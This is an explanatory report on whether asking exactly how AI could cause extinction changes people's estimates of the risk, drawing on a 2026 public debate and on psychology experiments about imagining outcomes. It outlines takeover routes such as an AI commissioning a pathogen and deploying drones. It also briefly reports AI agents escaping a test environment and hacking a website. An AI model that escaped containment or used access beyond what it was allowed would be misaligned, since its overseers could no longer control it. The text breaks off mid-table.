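# Asking exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe, and what the question does to people's estimates

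## What "tell me exactly how" asks for, and how a belief should respond

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Critics often ask them exactly how that would happen. Besides asking for information, this question may change how likely people think a catastrophe is. A concrete account could make it seem more likely, because people can picture it, or less likely, because they can see how many things would have to happen first.

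In this report, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A mechanism is a causal account of how an outcome would happen, such as "an AI designs a pathogen and gets a laboratory to make it". A scenario is narrower than a mechanism because it is one specific sequence of events, usually one of many that could lead to the outcome.

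### The argument of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X that accused both AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and reports his personal estimate that the chance of this within the next decade is above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything. According to TechSpot, he thought the risk from current models was low. His estimate was about AI systems that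 nobody had built, which is one reason it is hard to say exactly how they would cause a catastrophe.

When the warning reached people who had never followed the subject, the immediate response was to ask how it would happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and gave two broad paths, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A week later Scripps News published its own explainer, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) was willing to assume superintelligent machines with a motive to take over, but said he had never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how they would get from there to killing everybody.

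The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which began with a trend instead of a defense of any scenario. Each generation of AI models is more intelligent than the last, he argued, and he saw no good reason for the improvement to stop just short of human level. Pinker was attacking particular scenarios while Alexander was defending a general expectation, so both could be right without having answered each other.

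### Four things the question can ask for

Someone who asks "how, exactly?" may want to know whether any route to the outcome exists. In *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, Archer (2026) asks for this reason. He assumes for the sake of argument that a rogue superintelligence wants all eight billion people dead, then looks for a way it could kill them. An army of robots would need mines, refineries and chip factories, which humans would notice and could blow up. By one estimate he cites, a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia might kill more than five billion people, which would still leave survivors.

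A single mechanism would answer Archer, even an unlikely one, provided that every step is physically feasible and the last step is the outcome in question. He rightly complains that people run together mass death, the end of civilization and extinction. (A permanent loss of control is a different outcome again, and a route to it might not involve killing anyone.) Obstacles of the kind he lists cannot show that no route exists, as he admits, but insisting that there must be a route doesn't show that one exists either. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke lists engineered plagues, nuclear war, hijacked robots, self-replicating nanomachines and a planet remade to be unliveable, then adds that AIs might do something else that human brains cannot think of. That last item is a catch-all for any route not named. It may deserve a good share of the probability,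 but it doesn't help a reader who doubts that there is any route.

Other people want a probability, and a good answer to them is a number for a defined outcome by a deadline, covering every route together. Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Many publicly stated estimates are less precise. Axios points out that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or loss of control to others. It also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that when a question has too many strands to hold in your head, you can always make up a number. He has a point, but describing one strand in detail would not make the number sound.

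The question can also test how well the speaker knows the subject. Marcus treats it partly that way when he writes that the people giving these warnings know nothing about how war works. The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) does the same in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, where he complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. To pass, a speaker has to know the objections that a soldier or a virologist would raise and be able to say which steps are weak. A speaker can pass even if the scenario is very improbable.

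A speaker who can't say exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe gives listeners a reason to rely less on that speaker's estimate. How much this matters depends on how much they relied on it before and on which part of the subject the speaker couldn't explain. An AI researcher may be reliable on whether AI systems will slip out of human control but not on whether a virus could kill everyone, because the two questions require different expertise.

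Finally, people ask because they want to know what to prevent. The reporter Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon's post for giving the public and regulators nothing to act on, such as a project to shut down, a law to pass or a documented incident. The researcher Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a formula from risk analysis, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The hazard is the thing that does the damage, the exposure is what people stand to lose (here at most all human lives), and the vulnerability is how open people are to the hazard. He argues that if AI helps someone build a supervirus, the direct hazard is the virus, so prevention should go into public health institutions and liability rules for anyone who makes such things.

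An answer to this request identifies a point in the causal chain where somebody can intervene, which can be much less than a full mechanism. That point can also come before every particular mechanism. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* mentions a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. A ban that worked would block both the plague and robot scenarios, regardless of which was more likely. Benthall's formula is most useful to people who expect no such ban or doubt that it would hold.

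### Why one scenario gives only a lower limit

A scenario doesn't answer a request for a probability, and treating it as if it did is the easiest mistake to make. Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, two things happening together can never be more probable than either of them alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Every detail a writer adds to a scenario is another thing that has to be true, so it either lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged.

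Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens by quoting, in disbelief, the extinction passage from *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading bioweapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone gives a 20% chance to extinction by AI and thinks half of that probability comes from engineered disease, which leaves 10%. Given extinction by that route, she puts the chance that it happens in 2030 at one in ten, and the chance that such an attack needs a chemical trigger at one in twenty. That leaves 0.05%, or one in two thousand, before she accounts for the drones. She can therefore find the passage as far-fetched as Pinker does and keep her 20%. By Pinker's account, Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three,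 which doesn't commit him to thinking that the scenario is likely.

In general, if scenario S ends in catastrophe C, then

P(C) = P(S) + P(C by any other route).

The second term cannot be negative, so P(S) is a lower limit on P(C). P(S) is not an estimate of P(C), because the scenario contains no information about the size of the second term. Adding scenarios that do not overlap raises the limit, but the limit becomes an estimate only if the list is complete, and nobody can show that when the list ends with a catch-all.

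Critics can still challenge the general claim. By the conjunction rule, a catastrophe cannot be more probable than any condition that every route to it requires. Kaveh's main objection is of this kind. He thinks the scenarios ignore how long it takes to haul material around the planet, and how hard it is to prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. If only one scenario makes this mistake, the probability of the other routes is unaffected, but if every route needs the same impossible logistics, the general credence ought to fall too. So a critic who has found a flaw in one scenario still has to show that the other routes share it.

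### How far an answer should move a credence

Suppose someone asks for a mechanism and either gets a good one or doesn't. If she is a coherent reasoner, meaning her credences obey the rules of probability, her current credence equals the average of the credences she might hold afterwards, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold it. So if she knew that an hour of questioning would leave her more worried on average, she would already have grounds to be more worried and should raise her credence now.

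Suppose someone starts out 10% confident that the danger is real, meaning that the catastrophe will happen unless people change course. She asks well-informed people for a sound mechanism, one with no step that fails on inspection. She thinks they would produce one 90% of the time if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it is not. The second figure is high because sound mechanisms exist for plenty of things that never happen. For example, people have understood for decades how an all-out nuclear war would start, and there has not been one. Among 1,000 cases like hers, the numbers are as follows.

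| | Sound mechanism | No sound mechanism | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger real | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Danger not real | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Credence afterwards | 12.5% | 3.6% | 10% |

If she hears a decent answer, her estimate rises from 10% to 90/720, which is 12.5%. If she doesn't, it falls to 10/280, about 3.6%. She expects a decent answer 72% of the time and none 28% of the time, so her average estimate after asking is 0.72 × 12.5% + 0.28 × 3.6%, which is still 10%. She will probably hear a decent answer and raise her estimate a little, but there is a smaller chance that she hears none and lowers it a lot. Someone who looked only at the failures would think that asking "how?" is a powerful argument against the danger, while someone who looked only at the successes would think it a weak argument in favour.

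The size of the drop depends on the gap between 90% and 70%. Failing to answer is evidence against the danger only to the extent that a real danger would have made an answer easier to give. *On AI Doom* recounts that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear detonation might set off a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and mostly stopped worrying. The mechanism was definite and the physics was available, so the calculations would almost certainly have revealed a real danger. If they had a 99% chance of showing a danger that was real and a 5% chance of showing one that was not, then finding no danger would lower a 10% estimate to about 0.1%, while finding one would raise it to 69%.

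At the other extreme, some people say that nobody should expect to foresee a superior mind's methods, just as a weak chess player cannot name the moves that will beat her. On that view the two rates are nearly equal, so the credence should barely change whether or not someone can explain how. Someone who dismisses the lack of a mechanism on these grounds therefore cannot present a good mechanism as strong evidence. Critics face the same constraint. If no account, however careful, would have raised their credence, the absence of one should not lower it.

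Much of the autumn's dispute is about the size of this gap. Marcus and Kaveh think killing everyone is a matter of war and logistics, which people understand fairly well, so a real route should be easy enough to describe. The gap also shrinks if the person answering knows machine learning but no biology, or has a good reason not to publish instructions for a plague, because silence would then be common even if the danger were real.

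### When working it out teaches something

Unlike real people, the coherent reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. The Manhattan Project scientists made no new observation of the atmosphere when they did their calculation, but they were right to change their minds because they had worked out what their physics already implied.

If people change their estimates after working through a mechanism, the change alone does not show that they made a mistake. They may have found a route they had overlooked, or realized that a step they took for granted is very hard. The same is true of people who read a mechanism someone else wrote. If a thousand readers see the same good argument for the first time, they may all be right to change their estimates in the same direction.

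A rise in credence is suspicious if it doesn't depend on what people find. If simply being told to imagine how something would happen raises people's credence across unrelated topics, whether or not the outcomes later occur, then learning is a poor explanation for the rise. The best check is whether the later credences are closer to the truth than the earlier ones. Nobody can run that check for human extinction, so any evidence about accuracy has to come from questions that do get settled.

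### Two rival predictions

There are two psychological reasons to expect such a push, and they work in opposite directions. The first is vividness. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Joe Wiggins (2026) appeals to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. He imagines a new kind of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone over fifty years and thinks most people would hold off, yet similar figures for AI have caused no comparable reaction. If the reaction is missing because people can't picture the catastrophe, describing a concrete mechanism should raise their credence even when it gives them no new information. Forlini suggests that Coxon's post spread partly because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave people a tangible example. But that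 incident was also real evidence about what AI agents do, so we can't tell whether people responded to its vividness or to what they learned from it.

The other is effort. A person who struggles to construct the account may take the difficulty as a sign that the outcome is improbable, and their credence should fall. People who read a finished account can react similarly, because each detail is one more thing to doubt. Goedecke lists his routes and defends them against the usual objections, then says the idea still seems "too silly to credit". The two predictions conflict most directly when people have to construct the account themselves, because the task helps them picture the outcome but also makes them notice how hard it was to picture.

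## Experiments on imagining an outcome, easily or with effort

Psychologists tested both predictions on ordinary events decades before the argument about AI. Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) describes one of the earliest experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated Carter's chances higher than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the exercise made no difference to their forecasts of the team's record.

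Carter won, so the students who had imagined him winning gave more accurate estimates. But they had learned nothing about the election that the others didn't know. Carroll told them which candidate to imagine, and his instructions were not evidence about how Americans would vote. A coherent reasoner would have anticipated the effect of imagining the outcome and not changed her estimate.

### Picturing and explaining

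In both experiments, Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. This suggests that when people are asked for a mechanism, picturing the outcome accounts for most of any change in their estimates, and the causal account adds little. The evidence is weak, however, because Carroll divided 97 students among at least four groups, and about two dozen per group is too few to detect a modest extra effect.

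Explaining why an event might happen can raise people's estimates of its likelihood. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues gave participants the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it still thought it more likely. In another experiment that Hirt and Markman cite, people remained more confident in a social theory a week after explaining it.

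Imagining also affects what people expect in their own lives. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people asked to imagine winning a contest or getting arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted in 2002), note that homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. The subscriptions suggest that participants weren't just telling the experimenters what they seemed to want to hear. But imagining the enjoyment may have made people want cable television more without changing how probable they thought anything was.

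Most of these researchers explained their results by the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, define as judging how probable an event is by how easily instances of it come to mind. The heuristic is often sensible, because common events are usually easier to bring to mind than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency has made the event easy to think of, such as having just been asked to picture it.

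In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed the experiments and preferred a different explanation. He argues that people who explain or imagine something temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile they neglect the alternatives, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards. If Koehler is right, even a dry flow chart of an AI takeover could raise a reader's estimate of its probability, provided the reader assumed the takeover was real while working through it. The philosopher Rivadulla-Duró puts more weight on mental imagery, and argues in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* that imagining something in sensory form inclines people to believe it, much as seeing it would.

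Koehler's explanation also suggests that making people consider an alternative would reduce the bias. Hirt and Markman tested this in three experiments, in which participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes and then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome removed the bias, even when that outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because it prompted people to think of further possibilities. It worked only if they found the second outcome plausible. Someone who has just explained how AI could kill everyone could therefore also explain how people might build the same systems and keep control of them, though this is unlikely to help if she finds the second story implausible.

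### How much repetition adds

People who worry about AI may imagine the same frightening scenario many times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied how repeatedly imagining small everyday events affects how plausible they seem. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. For each combination, students had 12.5 seconds to imagine a positive, negative or neutral encounter that might happen within the next five years. The next day, they imagined half of the events three more times, then imagined all of them once more and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

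| Type of event | Average plausibility, imagined once that day | Average plausibility, imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repeatedly imagining emotional events made them seem more plausible, especially negative ones. The small rise for neutral events could easily be chance. The students at first found emotional events less plausible than neutral ones, but after four rounds the gap had closed. The rise tended to be larger in students whose feelings of arousal also grew more (a correlation of 0.59). It was also correlated with greater ease and detail, but less strongly. With only 30 people and correlational evidence, Szpunar and Schacter could not say which of these caused the rise. A 2015 experiment on 22 people, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future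 Events*, found a similar overall difference, with average ratings of 2.93 for events imagined often and 2.60 for the rest.

A half-point difference on a five-point plausibility scale can't be converted into a change in probability. Szpunar and Schacter avoided asking for likelihoods because the events were so unusual that the answers might all have clustered at the bottom of the scale. The same problem would arise with people who think an AI catastrophe is very improbable, and a scale too coarse to distinguish small probabilities wouldn't show a change from 1% to 3%.

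### Symptoms that are hard to imagine

In all these experiments the participants could picture the outcome without much trouble. Sherman and colleagues tested what happens when they can't. They told students about an invented disease called Hyposcenia-B. Some students were told that its symptoms were low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which most people have had. Others were told that they were a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. Then they all judged how likely they were to catch it.

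Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. With the unfamiliar symptoms, imagining made the disease seem less likely. The attempt to picture the symptoms must have made the difference, because the students who only read the description saw the same list, and an inflamed liver may have sounded rarer than a headache to them too. This is the best evidence for the view that a person who struggles to work out how AI would cause a catastrophe will come to think one less likely.

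A follow-up only partly replicated the result. DePalma and colleagues (1996), in *Increasing Perceptions of Disease Vulnerability Through Imagery*, gave undergraduates symptoms that were easy or hard to imagine and attributed them either to AIDS or to an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B. For the invented disease, the results matched the earlier ones. For AIDS, the difficulty of imagining the symptoms had no significant effect. Men felt more vulnerable to AIDS after imagining the symptoms than after reading them, whereas women felt significantly more vulnerable after reading them. The results may have differed between the diseases because students in 1996 already had opinions about their risk of AIDS but could not have had any about an invented disease.

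### From a feeling of difficulty to a judgment

The usual explanation of the reversal is that people notice how hard the task feels and draw a conclusion from that. Psychologists have mostly studied this inference with a simpler task, which *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) traces to Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991). Participants listed either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behavior and then rated how assertive they were. Those who listed twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed six, despite having produced twice as much evidence of assertiveness. When the examples were of unassertive behavior, those who listed twelve rated themselves as more assertive than those who listed six.

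Schwarz and colleagues thought participants reasoned roughly that finding twelve examples is hard, that it would be easy for an assertive person, and that they therefore can't be very assertive. The second step is wrong because nearly everyone struggles to find twelve. Suppose half of all people are assertive, and 90% of them find the task hard, compared with 95% of everyone else. Someone who finds it hard should then lower her credence that she is assertive from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or 48.6%. If she lowers it much further, she is attributing to herself a difficulty that the experimenter created. When a critic demands a complete, step-by-step account of an AI takeover, someone who struggles to give one could make the same mistake by lowering their estimate of the risk too far. Such an account would be hard to give for almost any future event, including many that will happen.

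Weingarten and Hutchinson's meta-analysis pooled 582 effect sizes from 263 studies. On average, whether people listed a few examples or many had a medium-sized effect on their judgments. How easy participants said the task had felt accounted for between a third and a half of that effect. One suggested explanation for the rest is that people who search for twelve examples come across more counterexamples. If so, they have learned something from the search and would be right to change their minds.

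The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect get published and studies that find none don't. Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated that correcting for this would shrink the standard effect by up to a third. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks the correction would leave almost no effect. In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, on the blog Replication Index, he points out that the original experiments were weak. The first had 36 participants, and its result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

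Schimmack then reanalyzes the data. A small study can reach statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect, so if journals favor significant results, the published effects will shrink as studies get larger. To correct for this, a statistician can fit a line to the studies:

effect = a + b × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is and falls as the sample grows, so the value of a is an estimate of what a perfectly precise study would find. When every study counts equally, Schimmack gets 0.115, on a scale close to that of a correlation. Much of the 0.115 comes from seven samples with fewer than ten people each. When larger studies count for more, he gets 0.006. He also collected 128 published tests, of which 83% were significant, and estimates that the figure would have been 8% if researchers had published every test they ran.

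Schimmack's reanalysis would not settle the matter alone, because corrections for publication bias depend on choices about which studies to include and how to weight them. Large new experiments avoid those choices. Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated the assertiveness experiment with about 1,300 people from a nationally representative sample and found no significant effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated it with 661 people and also found no significant effect. Schimmack puts the published effect at about 0.4 standard deviations, even after Weingarten and Hutchinson's correction. The test results he quotes from the two replications imply differences of roughly 0.06 and 0.09. Samples that large would almost certainly have revealed an effect of 0.4.

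Groncki and colleagues also ran three experiments with more than 300 people each, in which eyewitnesses gave more or fewer reasons for identifying someone, or recalled more or fewer times when their memory had been strong or weak. In three of their four experiments, the longer list felt harder, but it changed neither the eyewitnesses' confidence nor anyone's self-rated assertiveness. So the participants noticed the difficulty but did not use it in their judgments, and the effort prediction depends on people doing so.

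### Newer tests

Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, looked for the effect in a different kind of judgment. Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something after they see it paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. The paper reports two experiments with 392 participants in total. In the first, people saw unfamiliar brand logos alongside positive and negative words. They then recalled either one or four positive words, or one or four negative words, that had appeared with a logo, and rated the brand. Recalling four words felt harder but made no difference to the ratings. Across both experiments, participants who found recall easier showed stronger conditioning. They may simply have remembered the pairings better, so this doesn't show that the feeling of ease changed their opinions.

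*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (January 2026) comes closer to the question about AI, because its participants judged whether claims about the world were true. In the first experiment, 128 people read six news headlines, three real and three fake, chosen because the real ones were hard to tell from the fake ones. Each participant gave either two or six reasons why each headline was true, or two or six reasons why it was false, and then rated its credibility from 1 to 9. Giving six reasons felt harder and took much longer (the median session lasted 33 minutes, against 18 for two reasons), but it had no reliable effect on the credibility ratings. A second experiment, with 135 people and a 20-second time limit for some of them, had the same result.

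These newer tests share a weakness, which is that even the easier version of the task seems to have felt hard. In the headline experiment, people who had to give only two reasons rated the difficulty at about 7 out of 9. In the first experiment by Ingendahl and colleagues, people who had to recall a single word rated the ease of the task at only 2.7 out of 7. Such experiments could miss an effect that appears only when one version feels easy. This matters less for someone trying to describe an AI catastrophe, who is unlikely to find any version of the task easy.

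The side people had to argue did change how credible they found the headlines. In the first experiment, those who gave reasons for believing a headline rated its credibility at 4.9 on average, and those who gave reasons against it rated it at 3.7. This fits the older experiments on explanation, but most of the gap seems to come from the people who argued against a headline. The researchers had picked headlines that a separate group of students rated near 5, the middle of the scale, and arguing for a headline left people about there. If the same is true of AI, asking skeptics to list the obstacles to a catastrophe could lower their estimates more than asking believers to describe a route to one would raise theirs.

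### An election, a disease and an unprecedented event

The evidence that picturing or explaining an outcome makes people think it more likely is stronger than the evidence that difficulty doing so makes them think it less likely. Several research groups have found the increase, for outcomes as different as an election victory and a psychiatric patient's suicide. The effect is probably smaller than the early papers suggest, because most of them come from the same field and decades as the assertiveness experiments, and journals had the same reasons to prefer positive results.

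The evidence that people find an outcome less likely when it is hard to imagine now comes mainly from the experiment by Sherman and colleagues and its partial repetition. The large replications undermine the explanation psychologists usually give for that experiment's result, but they don't directly refute the result, since remembering examples of one's own behavior is a different task from imagining a disease one has never had. Schimmack allows that a feeling of ease may matter more when people have little stored knowledge to draw on. He notes unusually strong results from experiments on how expensive a store seemed and what people would pay for a trip to England, though nobody had yet repeated them in preregistered studies, where researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. People who hear about AI extinction for the first time may also have little knowledge to draw on.

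Both predictions are harder to apply to an event with no precedent. The students who imagined a Carter victory knew what an election and a winning candidate looked like, and those who imagined having Hyposcenia-B had at least been ill before. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a 2026 paper on how people think about the future climate, notes that sequences that follow a familiar script are often easier to construct, and that unprecedented futures take more imagination. An AI catastrophe should therefore be hard to picture whether or not it is likely.

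The difficulty of imagining an AI takeover is also less informative than it would be for an ordinary event. Tversky and Kahneman defended judging by availability on the grounds that frequent events are usually easier to bring to mind. An AI takeover has never happened, so ease can't reflect its frequency, and a person who finds one easy to picture may do so because of a film. Anyone can easily imagine life going on much as before, so if ease guides people's judgments, it will tend to favor that outcome until somebody supplies a takeover scenario.

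Most of the participants were students or members of the public who spent seconds or minutes on outcomes they had not thought about before. An AI researcher, by contrast, may have thought about extinction for years, and Weingarten and Hutchinson cite work suggesting that experts rely less on feelings of ease. Imagining extinction once more would probably change her estimate less than a single exercise changed those of Carroll's students, but her estimate may already reflect having pictured it many times. Newspaper readers who meet their first detailed scenario are more like the students, though they usually read a finished story, as in later studies of personalized stories about policy risks, and don't have to invent one.

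## Experiments on naming an outcome's separate causes

Goedecke's list of ways AI might kill everyone includes engineered plagues and self-replicating nanomachines, and ends with a catch-all. Such a list shouldn't change a reader's estimate unless it contains something she had overlooked, because "AI kills everyone" already covers every item. In experiments, though, naming causes often changes people's estimates, even when nobody asks them to imagine or explain anything. It usually makes the outcome seem more likely, but sometimes less.

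### Adding a cause to an outcome

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which stop a few large guesses from dominating.)

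By the conjunction rule, the suspension alone should have received the higher estimate. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They also found it among 245 students. Some put the chance of a North American flood drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, while others put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than to ask how likely the two are to occur together. To use invented figures, suppose a forecaster gives an invasion of Poland a 1% chance, and a breakdown in relations a 20% chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is only 0.2%, but she may answer higher because she has the 20% in mind. Similarly, someone who reads that an AI releases a lethal virus and humanity dies out may think mostly about whether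 the virus would kill everyone, and too little about whether an AI would release one.

Naming some causes raises people's estimates more than naming others. In another experiment, students ranked allegations against a Mr. P., a convicted smuggler under police investigation, by how likely they were. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted. For many readers, an AI paying an unsuspecting laboratory to make a pathogen may meet all three conditions, but self-replicating nanomachines probably seem too unlikely to meet the second.

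Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. But people also make the mistake when they see both versions. Of 115 students asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was someone else in the survey, only 29% of a new group made the equivalent mistake. So the link between age and heart attacks seems to account for about half of the errors.

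### Causes missing from a list

Adding a cause to an outcome produces a narrower event. Researchers can also keep the event the same and vary only how many of its causes they name. Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to divide a failure into its possible causes, and then divide those causes further. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when part of such a diagram is missing.

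*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each category caused. Some saw six named categories and a catch-all, "All Other Problems", while others saw a version with three of the named categories removed. The instructions warned everybody that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

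| Cause of the failure | Full diagram (93 people) | Shortened diagram (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

When the researchers removed the starting system, ignition and mischief, the catch-all should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. They divided most of the missing probability among the battery, the fuel system and the engine. When the researchers removed those three categories instead, the catch-all should have been 61.1%, but people gave it 22.7%.

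Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better. They gave the catch-all 21.5%, even though they must all have known that cars have ignition systems. Judging by mechanics who saw the full diagram, it should have been 44.1%. There were only 29 mechanics in all, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the shortfall is large.

These estimates are shares of a fixed total, so they don't show whether a shorter list makes the failure itself seem less likely. In a second study by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a shortened diagram thought a car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full one. This is the closest of their results to the question about AI. Someone who can name only one or two routes to catastrophe may underestimate the total risk because they give the catch-all too little weight.

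Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a category more importance when the diagram split it into two branches, although more detail throughout the diagram had only small effects. If the same is true of AI, engineered disease would look like a bigger part of the danger when listed as "a natural virus made deadlier" and "a virus designed from scratch" than when listed as a single item.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for why people neglect the catch-all category. Their results suggest that the main problem is availability, meaning that causes the diagram omits don't come to mind readily enough. Ambiguity about which category a cause belongs in can add to the neglect.

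### Support theory

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a single account of these results. It proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The support might come from statistics, or just from how well the description fits a stereotype.

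Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, H or its alternative A. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability of H:

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s(H) is the support for H and s(A) is the support for A. Only the ratio matters, so support has no particular unit. If "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9, the judged probability of catastrophe is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

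The theory also includes an assumption about unpacking, which means replacing a general description with a list of specific ways the event could happen. If H₁ and H₂ are the only two ways for H to happen and don't overlap, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

For example, "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" should have at least as much support as "homicide", which describes the same deaths. Koehler and colleagues explain that a list can remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked and draw more attention to ones they already had in mind.

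Suppose someone replaces "AI catastrophe" with three routes that together cover it, such as engineered disease, war and a gradual loss of control. If each route has a support of 0.6 and keeps all of it when the three are listed together, the total is 1.8 and the judged probability rises to 1.8 / (1.8 + 9), or 16.7%. The theory allows no higher probability with these numbers, because a list can have less support than the sum of its items' separate support, but not more. A coherent reasoner who already had all three routes in mind would stay at 10%, because the event is the same.

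The alternative can be unpacked too. People might avoid a catastrophe because AI progress stalls, because governments stop companies from building dangerous systems, or because researchers learn to control them. If each of these has a support of 5.4, the support for avoiding catastrophe rises from 9 to 16.2.

| How the question describes catastrophe | How it describes avoiding catastrophe | Support for each | Judged probability of catastrophe |
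|---|---|---|---|
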